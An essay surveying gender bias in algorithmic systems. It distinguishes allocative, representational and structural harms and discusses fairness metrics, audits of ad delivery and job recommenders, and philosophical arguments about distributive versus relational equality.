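# Gender bias in algorithmic systems: allocative, representational and structural harms

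## What the three kinds of harm are and where the distinction came from

An algorithmic system has gender bias when it systematically treats people differently because of their gender. The system may rank job applicants, place advertisements, translate text, answer image searches or recommend videos. Researchers classify the harm by whether it affects what people receive, how the system depicts them, or how it connects them to each other and to information. Most of this research compares women with men. Stanczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, point out that researchers often have to guess gender from names, which is imprecise and leaves out non-binary people.

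*Allocative harm* occurs when a system gives or withholds resources, opportunities or exposure unfairly between groups. "Exposure" here means how often and how prominently a system shows a person, an advertisement or a piece of content. Software that keeps refusing women's mortgage applications would cause this kind of harm. So would an advertising system that shows a vacancy mainly to men, because women who never hear of the job can't apply for it.

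*Representational harm* occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans, misdescribes or erases a group, whether or not anyone is refused anything. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor" into Hungarian, whose pronouns do not mark gender, and back into English. The result was "She is a nurse. He is a doctor." Nobody lost a job or a loan through that translation, so any harm it did lies in how it portrays women and men.

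*Structural bias* is a lasting skew in how a system links people and content, visible in the overall pattern of links and not in any single output. The term is used mainly in research on recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders content or people for each user. A site's video recommendations can be drawn as a network in which each video is a point and a line joins two videos that the site tends to recommend to the same accounts. Two users can each get sensible recommendations at every step and still end up in regions of the network with few lines between them. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such regions in the feeds of test accounts and measured the skew by properties of the whole network, such as density, the share of all possible lines that exist.

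### The 2017 distinction

The contrast between allocation and representation comes from *The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning*, a paper about software that picks up patterns from examples. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach first presented it to historians of computing, at a meeting that SIGCIS (2017) held in Philadelphia on 29 October of that year. Crawford's list of publications links to the conference programme rather than a full text, which may be why so many later authors cite a talk she gave a few weeks afterwards, either alongside the paper or instead of it.

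The talk had a much larger audience. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft and a co-founder of the AI Now institute, gave it as a keynote at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference that drew nearly 8,000 researchers to Long Beach, California, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. In her abstract, on the NeurIPS page *The Trouble with Bias*, she warned that the meaning of "bias" changes with one's discipline. According to detailed notes on Packt Hub, a technology publisher's site, she explained that statisticians use the word for a systematic difference between a sample and the population, while lawyers use it for judging from preconceptions rather than impartially weighing the facts. A model can therefore pass the engineers' test for bias and still produce a result that is biased in the lawyer's sense. Crawford's working definition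 of bias was a skew that produces a type of harm, but it did not specify which type.

Crawford then contrasted the two types. Allocation is a discrete transaction that happens at a definite moment, such as when a bank approves or rejects an application. It is easy to count and is understood in economic terms. Representation is cultural and slowly affects attitudes and beliefs, which makes it diffuse and hard to formalise or track. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her as saying that representational harm can occur "regardless of whether resources are being withheld".

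This contrast partly explains why engineers took up allocative harm first. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) remark that people usually discuss this type because they can measure it and more readily recognise it as harmful. That focus reflects convenience and convention, so it doesn't show which type does more damage.

Crawford also made the stronger claim that representational harm is at the root of allocative harm. Her example, which concerned race, was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 report that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see such an advertisement, think worse of the applicant and hire someone else. According to Gizmodo, Sweeney observed the pattern in the advertisements but only argued that employers could react this way. The example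 shows how a representational harm could lead to an allocative one, but it doesn't establish that representational harms lie behind allocative harms in general.

The keynote divided representational harm into five forms.

- *Stereotyping* repeats a fixed idea of what a group is like. Crawford's example was word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language software represents the meanings of words. Researchers had found that embeddings learned from ordinary text completed "man is to woman as computer programmer is to" with "homemaker".
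- *Recognition* failures make a group invisible to a system. In the narrow sense the fault is technical (the camera software does not find the face). In the broad sense it concerns respect and personhood.
- *Denigration* is the use of offensive or degrading labels. The best-known case is again racial: Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas.
- *Under-representation* shows too few members of a group. An image search for "CEOs" turned up a single woman, at the very bottom of the page.
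- *Ex-nomination* makes one group the norm by leaving it unnamed. Stanczak and Augenstein give the pair "politician" and "female politician".

These forms overlap a good deal. Sun and colleagues sorted common faults in language software under four of them, leaving out ex-nomination, and put the programmer and homemaker analogy under all four.

### Two meanings of "structural"

Crawford's scheme had two types of harm and no separate category for the links inside a recommender system. She used the phrase "structural bias" for something else, which she described as a social issue first and a technical issue second, according to Packt Hub's notes. Tan and colleagues use the same phrase for a property of a network, so someone reading both literatures can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other.

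In the network sense, the skew comes from the ranking system's own rules. A common rule is collaborative filtering, which recommends to a user what users with similar records have chosen. Suppose a woman watches two videos about sewing. The system finds other accounts with sewing in their records and offers her what they watched next. She can only click on what she is offered, so her record becomes more like theirs, and the next round of matching draws on a still narrower set. After many rounds, the network has clusters with many links inside each and few between them. Small initial differences between women's and men's habits are enough to produce this, even if the system has no data on anyone's gender.

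The other sense comes from political philosophy. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that structural injustice often arises without anyone doing anything blameworthy. Ordinary rules and practices together keep a group worse off, and a decision system that is not biased in the usual sense can perpetuate the inequality.

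Zhang and Hosoi formalize this with a model of lending in which the lender approves every applicant whose probability of repaying is above a single threshold. An approved applicant's probability of repaying next time rises by *k* if they pay on time and falls by *ck* if they pay late, where *c* is the severity of the penalty. Rejected applicants' probabilities don't change. For an approved applicant with probability *p*, the expected change is therefore *kp* − *ck*(1 − *p*). If *k* = 0.05 and *c* = 1, an approved applicant at 90% can expect to rise by four points and one at 60% by one point. The expected gap between them grows from 30 points to 33, even though the lender applied the same rule to both and made no error. Zhang and Hosoi prove that, under fairly mild conditions, no common threshold narrows the gap between the averages of a better-off and a worse-off group in the next round.

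That model contains no network, and a society with no pay gap between women and men could still have a video site that sorts its users into closed clusters. The two therefore need separate names. *Structural bias* refers to the pattern of links inside a system, and *structural injustice* to the condition of a society. (Linguists have a third use, for sentences whose grammar carries an assumption about gender.) Anyone with the data can compute structural bias, but calling a society unjust also takes a moral argument, and so does claiming that a skewed network harms someone.

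### Systems that work less well for women

Early writers differed on how to classify the harm when a speech recogniser mishears women more often than men. Sun and colleagues described better performance on the majority gender as a sign of allocation bias, but in the same paper they listed speech software that works better with male voices as a case of recognition and under-representation, which are both forms of representational harm. The linguist Emily Bender, summarising the 2017 work on lecture slides, listed "quality of service" separately.

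Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, chose the separate entry. To find out how computing researchers describe harm, they searched a large database of computing literature, followed up citations, and added reports from other organisations. They found 210 items and kept 172. Two researchers recorded how each one defined harm. After grouping the definitions in repeated rounds and testing the result with engineers, product managers and ethicists, the team ended with five kinds of harm.

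| Kind of harm | What goes wrong | An example that bears on gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representational | A system reinforces the lower standing of a social group | Digital assistants that echo the idea of women as submissive |
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources in areas that affect material well-being | A recruiting tool that ranks men's résumés higher |
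| Quality-of-service | A system fails more often for some groups | Speech recognition with unequal error rates for women and men |
| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self | Stalking through a connected car or phone |
| Social system or societal | Systems do damage at the scale of a whole society | Technology that makes sexual activity without consent seem normal |

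Of the five kinds of harm, Shelby and colleagues found strong agreement on the definitions of three: allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms. They developed the other two categories, interpersonal and societal harms, during their own sorting. They warn that the categories overlap and that one system can cause several kinds of harm at once.

Face analysis shows why the extra category is useful. Suresh and Guttag cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 finding that publicly available programs performed significantly worse on dark-skinned women. When the software misreads a woman's face, it has worked badly for her even if she hasn't lost a loan or a job and it hasn't demeaned her in front of anyone else. Shelby and colleagues describe the resulting harms as feelings of exclusion, extra effort to make the software work, and loss of the benefit that other users get. If an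 employer then uses the same software to screen video applications, its poor performance can keep her from getting the job, which is an allocative harm. I suggest classifying such cases by the consequences of the failure.

How to classify unequal exposure is less settled. Shelby and colleagues list the unequal visibility of social groups under representational harm and tie allocative harm to material well-being. Tan and colleagues count unequal exposure to political videos as allocative because they regard information as something a platform distributes. Unequal exposure to job advertisements is allocative under both definitions, but unequal exposure to news videos is allocative only under the broader one. The table has no row for structural bias. The closest entry is the "information bubble", which Shelby and colleagues classify as a societal harm.

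### One job site, three faults

An invented example helps show how far these faults are independent. A job site has 1,000 men and 1,000 women as members, all equally qualified for and interested in a certain trade. The site shows an advertisement for the trade to 60 of the men and 30 of the women, so men have a 6% chance of seeing it and women have a 3% chance. Women make up 40% of the trade but appear in 10 of the 50 photographs of people at work on the site's page about it. The site also suggests ten contacts to each member. A typical woman's list includes eight women in lower-paid work, while a typical man's includes two.

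The owners can repair any one of these without touching the others.

| | Members who see the advertisement | Women in the photographs | Suggested contacts, out of ten, who are women in lower-paid work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As found | 60 men, 30 women | 20% | 8 for a woman, 2 for a man |
| Advertisement repaired | 45 men, 45 women | 20% | 8 for a woman, 2 for a man |
| Photographs repaired | 60 men, 30 women | 40% | 8 for a woman, 2 for a man |
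| Contacts repaired | 60 men, 30 women | 20% | 5 for a woman, 5 for a man |

If the site fixes only how it shows the advertisement, fifteen more women see the vacancy. But four out of five workers pictured on the page they click through to are still men, and the women's contacts still include few people who could tell them what the trade pays or recommend them. If the site fixes only the photographs, the page gives a fair picture of the trade, but the site still shows the vacancies mostly to men. Fixing only the contacts changes whom a woman might hear from, but not who sees the advertisement or what the page shows.

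The faults also differ in how easy they are to notice. If the site releases the figures, anyone can see the gap by counting who saw the advertisement. Any visitor can look at the photographs. The skew in the suggested contacts is harder to notice because no single suggestion is wrong. Suggesting a former colleague to a care worker is reasonable, for example, and the skew appears only when someone compares many lists.

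All of this holds on the day of the repair but might not a year later. If the advertising software learns from clicks, and women who have seen mostly men in the photographs click less often, the split of 45 and 45 could drift back towards 60 and 30. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether people behave that way.

The right target is also more obvious for some repairs than for others. For the advertisement, it is equal treatment of equally qualified and interested people. For the photographs, the owners chose the trade's actual 40%, though someone could argue for half. For the contacts, they evened out the lists at five and five, but a woman may have good reasons to want her old colleagues on her list, and there is no outside figure for how many it should include.

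## The view that unequal allocation is the central harm

The advertisement gives a woman the simplest grounds for complaint of any fault on the invented job site. The job was paid, 6% of the men saw the advertisement compared with 3% of the women, and nothing about the women explains the difference. People who regard allocation as the central harm want complaints about biased systems to take this form wherever possible.

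People who hold this view argue that missing out on a job, a loan or a flat changes what a person can do next year, and that the effects build up, since someone who misses a first job also misses the experience a second employer will ask for. Once the injured person finds out about the loss, she can say what it was, without having to persuade anyone that a picture was demeaning or that a stranger thought less of her after seeing it. People who disagree about most questions of gender can also still agree that two equally good applicants should have the same chance.

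Another argument for this view is that unequal allocation can be counted. If an auditor publishes a gap in outcomes, others can repeat the test, and both can retest later to see whether a repair worked. A company can't easily dismiss a gap that others have confirmed.

Discrimination law already covers losses of this kind. In the United States, it protects access to housing, work, education and financial services, as Ekstrand, Das and colleagues explain in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2022), a survey of research on search engines and recommender systems. Under the "disparate impact" standard, a person can challenge a practice because it falls disproportionately on a protected group, without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. Proving the disproportion is only the first step, and isn't enough to win the case.

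In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2025) writes that most researchers on fairness in machine learning share the idea that unequal allocation is the central harm. Kong considers this idea incomplete, and regards a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, which makes equality of opportunity the goal, as its leading statement.

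### Measuring an unequal allocation

The simplest measure is the *ratio of selection rates*:

(women selected ÷ women eligible) ÷ (men selected ÷ men eligible)

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. On the job site, "selected" means a member saw the advertisement, so the ratio is 0.03 ÷ 0.06, or 0.5. The formula does not account for qualifications. That did not matter on the job site, where everyone was equally qualified, but in most real cases somebody will object that the two groups differ in their qualifications.

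The *true-positive rate* answers that objection by looking only at people who ought to be selected. For a gender *g*, it is the probability that the system selects a person, given that the person is qualified:

TPR(*g*) = P(selected | qualified, gender = *g*)

The system satisfies this standard when TPR(women) − TPR(men) = 0, where TPR is the true-positive rate. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for something, and 100 of the women and 200 of the men are qualified. If the system selects 80 of the qualified women, 160 of the qualified men and nobody else, both true-positive rates are 80% and it meets the standard. But it selects 8% of all the women and 16% of all the men, so it fails a test based on the ratio of selection rates, which is 0.5.

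Which test to trust depends on why fewer women were qualified. Kong describes three views of equal opportunity discussed by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. On the narrow view, similarly qualified people should have similar chances, however they became qualified. On the broad view, society should be arranged so that people of equal ability and ambition have equal prospects, which is a task more for schools than for software. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prefer a middle view, on which decision-makers discount some of the differences that past injustice produced.

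A study of Uber traced women drivers' lower earnings to experience, speed and location, and concluded that neither the algorithm nor the customers discriminated. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that harassment drives women off the platform before they gain experience, that people judge women more harshly for driving fast, and that safety worries keep women away from better-paid routes. If they are right, comparing only drivers with the same experience, speed and routes leaves this unfairness out of the measurement.

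Neither formula fits a ranking, where nobody gets a plain yes or no. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat attention as the scarce resource that a ranking hands out. A job applicant's chance of an interview depends heavily on whether employers scroll far enough to see her. They define the exposure of a person *i* as

Exposure(*i*) = Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the system puts *i* in position *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the importance of that position, ideally the share of users who look at it. For *v*ⱼ they use a standard approximation, 1 ÷ log(1 + *j*). With logarithms to base 2, the first six positions are worth 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36.

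In Singh and Joachims's example, six people apply for a software job. The three men have probabilities of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 of being relevant to an employer, and the three women 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Ranking by relevance puts the men in the top three places, so their average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The paper describes this as 30% less exposure for the women, which appears to be the absolute gap of 0.32. Relative to the men, the women get about 45% less exposure, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower.

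One remedy is to require equal average exposure for the two groups. Another makes exposure proportional to merit:

Exposure(women) ÷ *U*(women) = Exposure(men) ÷ *U*(men)

Here *U* is a group's average relevance. In the example, the men's side of the equation is about 1.75 times the women's. No single order of six people will usually satisfy such a rule exactly, so the method draws the order by a weighted lottery, and the rule holds on average over many searches. Equal exposure lowers the ranking's usefulness to employers only slightly in this case, from 3.8193 to 3.8031 on the standard score, or about 0.4%. But the equal-exposure rule does not take account of relevance. It would produce the same alternating list if the women's relevance were close to zero, and the loss of usefulness would then be much larger.

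The merit-based rule has a different weakness, which Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote. The women's slightly lower relevance might exist only because 3% of employers are biased against women, in which case the formula would give women proportionally less attention because of that bias.

### The surgeons in *Bias in Bios*

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) showed how a gap in true-positive rates can affect a profession. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that named each person's occupation, and trained software to infer it from the rest. A recruiting tool performs much the same task when it searches for surgeons among people who haven't filled in a job title. The software is now outdated. Its simplest version only recorded which words a biography contained, and researchers now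 test language models directly on hiring decisions.

That version recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so a group of 1,000 surgeons would include 854 men and 146 women. The software would recognise about 606 of the men and 80 of the women, so women would make up only 11.6% of the surgeons seen by a recruiter who relied on it.

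The same pattern appears in occupations other than surgery. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that when a gender is the minority in an occupation and has the lower true-positive rate, it must make up a smaller share of the people the classifier correctly identifies than of the occupation itself. The two conditions tended to occur together in their data, where the correlation between women's share of an occupation and women's true-positive rate minus men's was 0.85. Men were disadvantaged in the same way in occupations where they were scarce.

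To hide gender, the team deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. This narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but the correlation only fell to 0.74. A second program, trained to predict gender from the cleaned biographies, was right up to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team compares this to orchestras that audition players behind a curtain but also need a carpet, because the sound of the players' shoes can reveal their gender.

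They also simulated repeated rounds in which only the people found in one round could enter the next, and the minority's share kept shrinking. Real professions take in newcomers, so the simulation indicates a direction but isn't a forecast.

### How a neutral advertisement reaches more men

The software in *Bias in Bios* made mistakes about women. An advertising platform such as Facebook can produce an unequal result without that kind of mistake and without any instruction from the advertiser.

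1. The advertiser chooses an audience, say all adults in a country, and states the most it will pay for a click.
2. Each time someone in that audience opens a page with room for an advertisement, the platform holds an instant auction among all the advertisers who want that person.
3. For each advertisement, the platform predicts how likely the person is to respond.
4. The platform combines the bid with the prediction and an estimate of quality, and shows the advertisement with the highest total.

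Suppose an employer bids $0.20 per click for everyone, and women are somewhat more likely than men to click. The only rival is a household goods shop that values female customers more. The shop is invented, but the employer's click rates come from the field test described below. Leaving out the quality estimate, the bids might compare like this.

| Person viewing the page | Employer's bid, per thousand views | Shop's bid, per thousand views | Advertisement shown |
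| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man | $0.20 × 0.131% × 1,000 = $0.26 | $0.20 | Job |
| Woman | $0.20 × 0.167% × 1,000 = $0.33 | $0.50 | Household goods |

A woman can be the better prospect for an employer but never see its job ad because a shop outbids the employer to advertise to her. This can happen even when the employer treats everyone alike and the shop is only trying to attract customers.

A platform's predictions can have the same effect even when rivals bid the same for both sexes. If the platform expects women to ignore an advertisement for forestry work, it multiplies the employer's bid by a smaller number for women than for men, so the employer loses the auctions to reach women. Whether the prediction is accurate or rests on a stereotype in old data, women who never see the advertisement have no chance to show that the prediction was wrong about them.

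### Testing the price explanation

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) report a field test that suggests ad prices can cause unequal allocation. They ran one Facebook advertisement in 191 countries, with a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). They targeted men and women over 18 and capped the bid at $0.20 a click, then raised the cap to at most $0.60 in 29 countries where too few people had seen the ad.

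The advertisement appeared about 2.53 million times on men's screens and about 1.98 million times on women's. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more showings than women, compared with 15% more among those aged 18 to 24.

Lack of interest doesn't explain the gap, because women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of showings, against 0.131%). Women also weren't hard to find on Facebook, since they made up 54% of its American users. The researchers then used World Bank figures to check whether the software had learned local prejudice. The gap was no larger in countries where women had less schooling, less paid work or weaker legal equality, though the equality index covered only 42 of the countries.

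The remaining possible explanation was that women cost more to advertise to. The average price paid per click was about 12 cents for both sexes, but this figure covers only the auctions that the advertiser won. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each group. The recommended bids were higher for women on average, and the difference was especially large in the age group where the advertisement had missed the most women. Data from an online retailer suggested that advertisers bid more for women because women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to buy something.

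In the raw figures, men clicked 3,570 times and women 3,507 times, close enough that Facebook's software might have been equalizing clicks between them. The researchers rejected this explanation because clicks varied widely between age groups and they had no evidence that Facebook had such a policy.

The price explanation reverses Gary Becker's argument that competition gradually reduces discrimination because a firm willing to hire the people others reject can hire them cheaply. On Facebook, women were more expensive to reach, so advertisers trying to save money reached fewer of them. Lambrecht and Tucker add that publishing the code would not have warned a regulator, who would have seen only a program for keeping advertisers' costs down. They tried to correct the imbalance with separate campaigns for women and men, but Facebook refused on the ground that federal law forbids targeting a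 job advertisement at one gender.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) provided more direct evidence about price in *Discrimination through optimization*. They bought hundreds of Facebook advertisements and varied one factor at a time. In one experiment, that factor was the daily budget, which ranged from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. An advertiser with little money evidently loses auctions to reach women before it loses auctions to reach men.

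### Prediction without any clicks

The same team then held the budget and target audience fixed and changed the content. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. Most of this skew came from the image. When the researchers swapped the two images partway through a run, the audiences almost completely reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

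Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's software had learned from early viewers or had classified the picture in advance. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine images 98% transparent, so that a person saw a white square but the file still held the picture. When the images were targeted at all adult American users, the audience was about 60% men for the masculine images and about 45% men for the feminine ones. Viewers couldn't see the images and so could not have caused the difference, which means the platform was almost certainly classifying the images by machine and choosing audiences on that basis.

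The team advertised real vacancies for eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, to the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget. In the most extreme cases, the lumber-industry advertisements reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Because all the advertisements faced the same competitors, the price of reaching women can't explain the difference. The researchers caution that their results describe their own advertisements, not job advertising in general.

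A platform could respond that perhaps fewer women are qualified for lumber work, or want it, and that its software reflects this difference. American law lets employers prefer people with qualifications that the job really requires, and it isn't settled how far, if at all, that law covers advertising platforms.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed an audit around this answer. They ran pairs of advertisements for jobs that need the same qualifications, at companies whose workforces differ in their mix of men and women. Delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart requires similar skills, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If the platform delivers advertisements according to qualifications, both should reach the same mix of men and women. The other pairs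 were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a jeweller and a car dealer.

LinkedIn doesn't tell advertisers the gender of the people they reach, so the team used geography. From North Carolina's voter records they built an audience with men from one half of the counties and women from the other half, and read gender off the county. They repeated the test with other audiences, including some with the halves swapped. To judge whether two audiences differed by more than chance, they calculated

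*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women who saw each advertisement, *s* is the share in both audiences combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the audiences. A value of *Z* beyond 1.96 counted as a real difference.

Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a significantly more male audience than the Instacart one, matching the gender makeup of the companies' existing workforces. The team found no significant skew on LinkedIn. Differences in qualifications therefore don't explain the skew in the driver advertisements on Facebook, and the contrast with LinkedIn suggests that selling advertisements doesn't inevitably produce this kind of skew.

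The LinkedIn result needs more caution. In the smallest run, with 340 showings of each advertisement, the test would not detect a gap of less than about seven percentage points, though many runs were much larger. The pairing also hides anything that affects both advertisements equally. If it costs more to show advertisements to women, both the pizza job and the grocery job will reach fewer women, *s*₁ will still equal *s*₂, and the audit will show no skew. Imana and colleagues designed the test this way to isolate the platform's own choices, but a platform could therefore pass their audit and still show the pattern that Lambrecht and Tucker found.

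### Audits since 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook, has since introduced a Variance Reduction System that steers delivery towards the make-up of the people eligible to see an advertisement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery (2025)* tested it with uploaded lists that contained equal numbers of men and women. With the system on, the audience was still 45% male and 55% female. Meta had matched more of the women's names than the men's to accounts, so the list it worked from already had this split, and the system reproduced it accurately. Every formula for fair allocation has this difficulty, because someone must first decide who counts as eligible.

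Test advertisements also don't show what happens to an organisation that is really trying to reach people. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examines a live campaign that promoted resources for small-business owners. Its review of earlier audits finds persistent skew against historically disadvantaged groups in advertising for education, employment and housing. It also cites Baumann and colleagues, who point out that when groups respond to an advertisement at different rates, delivering it equally lowers its performance even if the platform's predictions are perfect. Some of the skew is therefore profitable, and better software alone won't remove it.

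### Four Chinese job boards

Job boards also recommend vacancies to their members, and an applicant's behaviour affects what she is shown next. In *Measuring Algorithmic Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (2021), the economist Shuo Zhang audited the four largest job boards in China. For 35 types of job on each board, Zhang created pairs of profiles that were identical except for gender, in a younger version and an older one with ten more years of experience. Zhang then used the profiles to apply for the jobs at the top of their lists, in up to three rounds, and recorded how the recommendations changed.

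Overall, 9.72% of the recommended jobs went to only one member of a pair. This share rose from 7.7% at the start to 18.4% after three rounds of applications. Recruiters seem to have contributed too, since the lists diverged more when more recruiters had opened the profiles.

Two lists can differ for reasons other than gender, because a board's recommendations also change with time and chance. Zhang also found that about three in four recommendations differed when jobs had to appear in the same position on both lists to count as the same, but that measure is especially sensitive to such changes. The systematic differences in content are better evidence of an effect of gender. Jobs shown only to men required slightly more experience (0.08 years) and advertised wages 1.9% higher than those shown only to women, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

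The wording differed more clearly than the pay. Descriptions of the jobs that only women saw mentioned administrative tasks, flexible hours and parental leave more often, and called for patience, carefulness and sometimes a certain face or figure. The men's jobs involved more leadership, night work, overtime and stock options. A defender of the allocation view can count most of this as unequal allocation, since hours and stock options are things a worker gets. The request for a certain figure is harder to count this way, because every woman who reads it learns what the employer thinks she is for, even if she never wanted the job.

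### Whether respect can be handed out

One way to keep allocation central is to count more things as goods. Economists and lawyers routinely talk about distributing opportunity, though it isn't a physical thing. So perhaps respect is also a good, a demeaning stereotype is a burden, and fairness means equal shares of both.

Kong considers this proposal and rejects it, drawing on two political philosophers. Elizabeth Anderson argues that esteem and standing are relations between people, so they cannot be divided up and handed out to individuals. Iris Marion Young similarly objected to treating rights, opportunities and self-respect as possessions, because they concern what people can do and the rules they follow in dealing with each other. Kong also asks why the shares of respect should be equal. The natural answer is that people are moral equals, but that is already a claim about how they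 should relate to each other, and talking about shares adds nothing to it.

The objection is weaker when the thing being allocated is attention. Only one applicant can be ranked first, and in the example of the six applicants, total exposure is the same whatever the order. Whatever one person gains, the others lose, so it makes sense to ask who got how much. But the formula doesn't measure the manner of the attention. An image search for "lawyer" could give women exactly half the exposure, sexualise every one of them, and still get a perfect score.

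Respect has no fixed supply, so an employer can start taking women engineers seriously without taking the men less seriously. Status is a harder case because high rank is scarce. Women and men could satisfy a rule of equal shares by taking turns holding the higher rank, but people who object to a hierarchy of the sexes aren't asking for that.

Kong follows the philosopher Nancy Fraser in treating distribution and social relations as both basic, with neither reducible to the other, and so does not conclude that allocation matters less. A theory concerned only with relations could neglect lost wages as easily as a theory of distribution neglects contempt. This seems right as an account of what is wrong with the harms. It is still compatible with a more modest version of the allocation view, which holds that unequal access to jobs and credit should be repaired first because the losses are urgent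 and an outsider can check the remedy. Whether that order makes sense depends partly on how far a fair allocation can last while the depictions around it stay the same.

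## The view that demeaning or erasing depictions are harms in their own right

Chien and Danks (2024) argue in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* that a woman may suffer a representational harm if a bank's software wrongly scores her as a credit risk and the score makes her think badly of herself, even if the bank still lends her the money. An auditor who counted only loans would miss this harm.

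People who think demeaning or erasing depictions are harms in their own right can accept the whole case against unequal job advertising. They only reject the idea that a woman must lose a job or be denied a loan because of a depiction before she can object to it. Suppose a public library lends to women and men on the same terms, and both borrow the same books in the same numbers, but a notice over the desk says that lady readers should ask the staff for something easy. The notice hasn't changed what women borrow, so there is no unequal share of books to correct. Most people would still think the women had a complaint, and would want the library to take the notice down rather than add another one insulting men.

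### Standing as well as shares

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) distinguishes *distributive equality*, in which people have equal shares of some good, from *relational equality*, in which members of a community treat each other as equals, without ranks of superior and inferior. People objected to relational inequality before the term existed. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft complained that society trained girls from infancy to act weak, soft and obedient, and then took the result as proof that women were naturally inferior. Dividing property equally would not by itself have ended that training.

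Kong uses Elizabeth Anderson's account of three kinds of social hierarchy to explain what a biased system does wrong. In a hierarchy of *esteem*, publicly accepted stereotypes mark a group as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of *standing*, institutions routinely give some people's interests more weight than others'. In a hierarchy of *domination*, some people hold arbitrary power over the rest. Kong places stereotyping and demeaning depictions under esteem, since a model that always draws a chief executive as a man makes the job seem more suitable for men. Erasure falls under standing, because when face-recognition software fails on Black women, their interests count for less wherever banks or the police use it.

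A group can be both overlooked and stereotyped. Kong cites a study in which searches for "lesbian wedding" mostly returned heterosexual weddings, and notes that image generators may respond to the word "lesbian" with sexualised pictures. Iris Marion Young called this combination *cultural imperialism*. The dominant group's outlook is treated as universal, so other people are left out of depictions of ordinary life, such as weddings, while being singled out as a type.

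Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reach a similar conclusion from research on language. Labels sort people into groups and convey where each group ranks. People pass on beliefs about a group through the words they use for it, and stereotypes repeated in books, news and television provide a justification for keeping the group in its current position. Campaigners for gender-fair language hope that speaking of women and men more equally will make their social standing more equal. The fierceness of disputes over labels is evidence that they matter. Software that writes, translates and captions now helps spread such labels and stereotypes, so Blodgett and colleagues urge researchers to treat representational harms as "harmful in their own right". They criticise papers that justify studying stereotypes by an imagined, unmeasured effect on résumé screening.

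Most of this evidence comes from people talking and writing to each other, and it doesn't establish how much harm a translation program adds. It plausibly applies to software too, because readers see the same words either way. But one stereotyped caption among millions can't detectably lower women's standing. Defenders of the view can reply that the harm comes from the pattern of such depictions and falls on women as a group.

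### Four harms in image tagging

In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat demeaning or erasing depictions as harms in their own right. They studied image tagging, in which software attaches words to a picture so that people can search for it or blind users can hear what it shows. Tags rarely determine who gets a job, but they pick out what is important in a picture, and people read them. Katzman and colleagues identify four ways tags can help keep a group in a lower position.

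- *Reifying* a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. Software that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" assumes that gender is visible and that there are only two.
- *Stereotyping* applies an over-general belief about a group. Some systems regularly tagged women doctors as nurses, and some often tagged women on snowboards as men.
- *Demeaning* a group suggests that its members deserve less respect. A system does this if it accurately applies the tag "women" to white women but not to Black women.
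- *Erasing* a group means failing to acknowledge it or the things bound up with its identity. For a photograph of suffragists marching, the tags "people", "walking" and "street" are all correct, but they leave out why the women were there.

Correct tags can stereotype too. Some systems tend to tag men with their professions and women with their looks. Every tag may be true, but together they suggest that what matters about men is their work and about women their appearance. Drawing on the philosopher Erin Beeghly, Kong argues that falsity isn't the only thing wrong with stereotypes, because they also help to keep one group above another.

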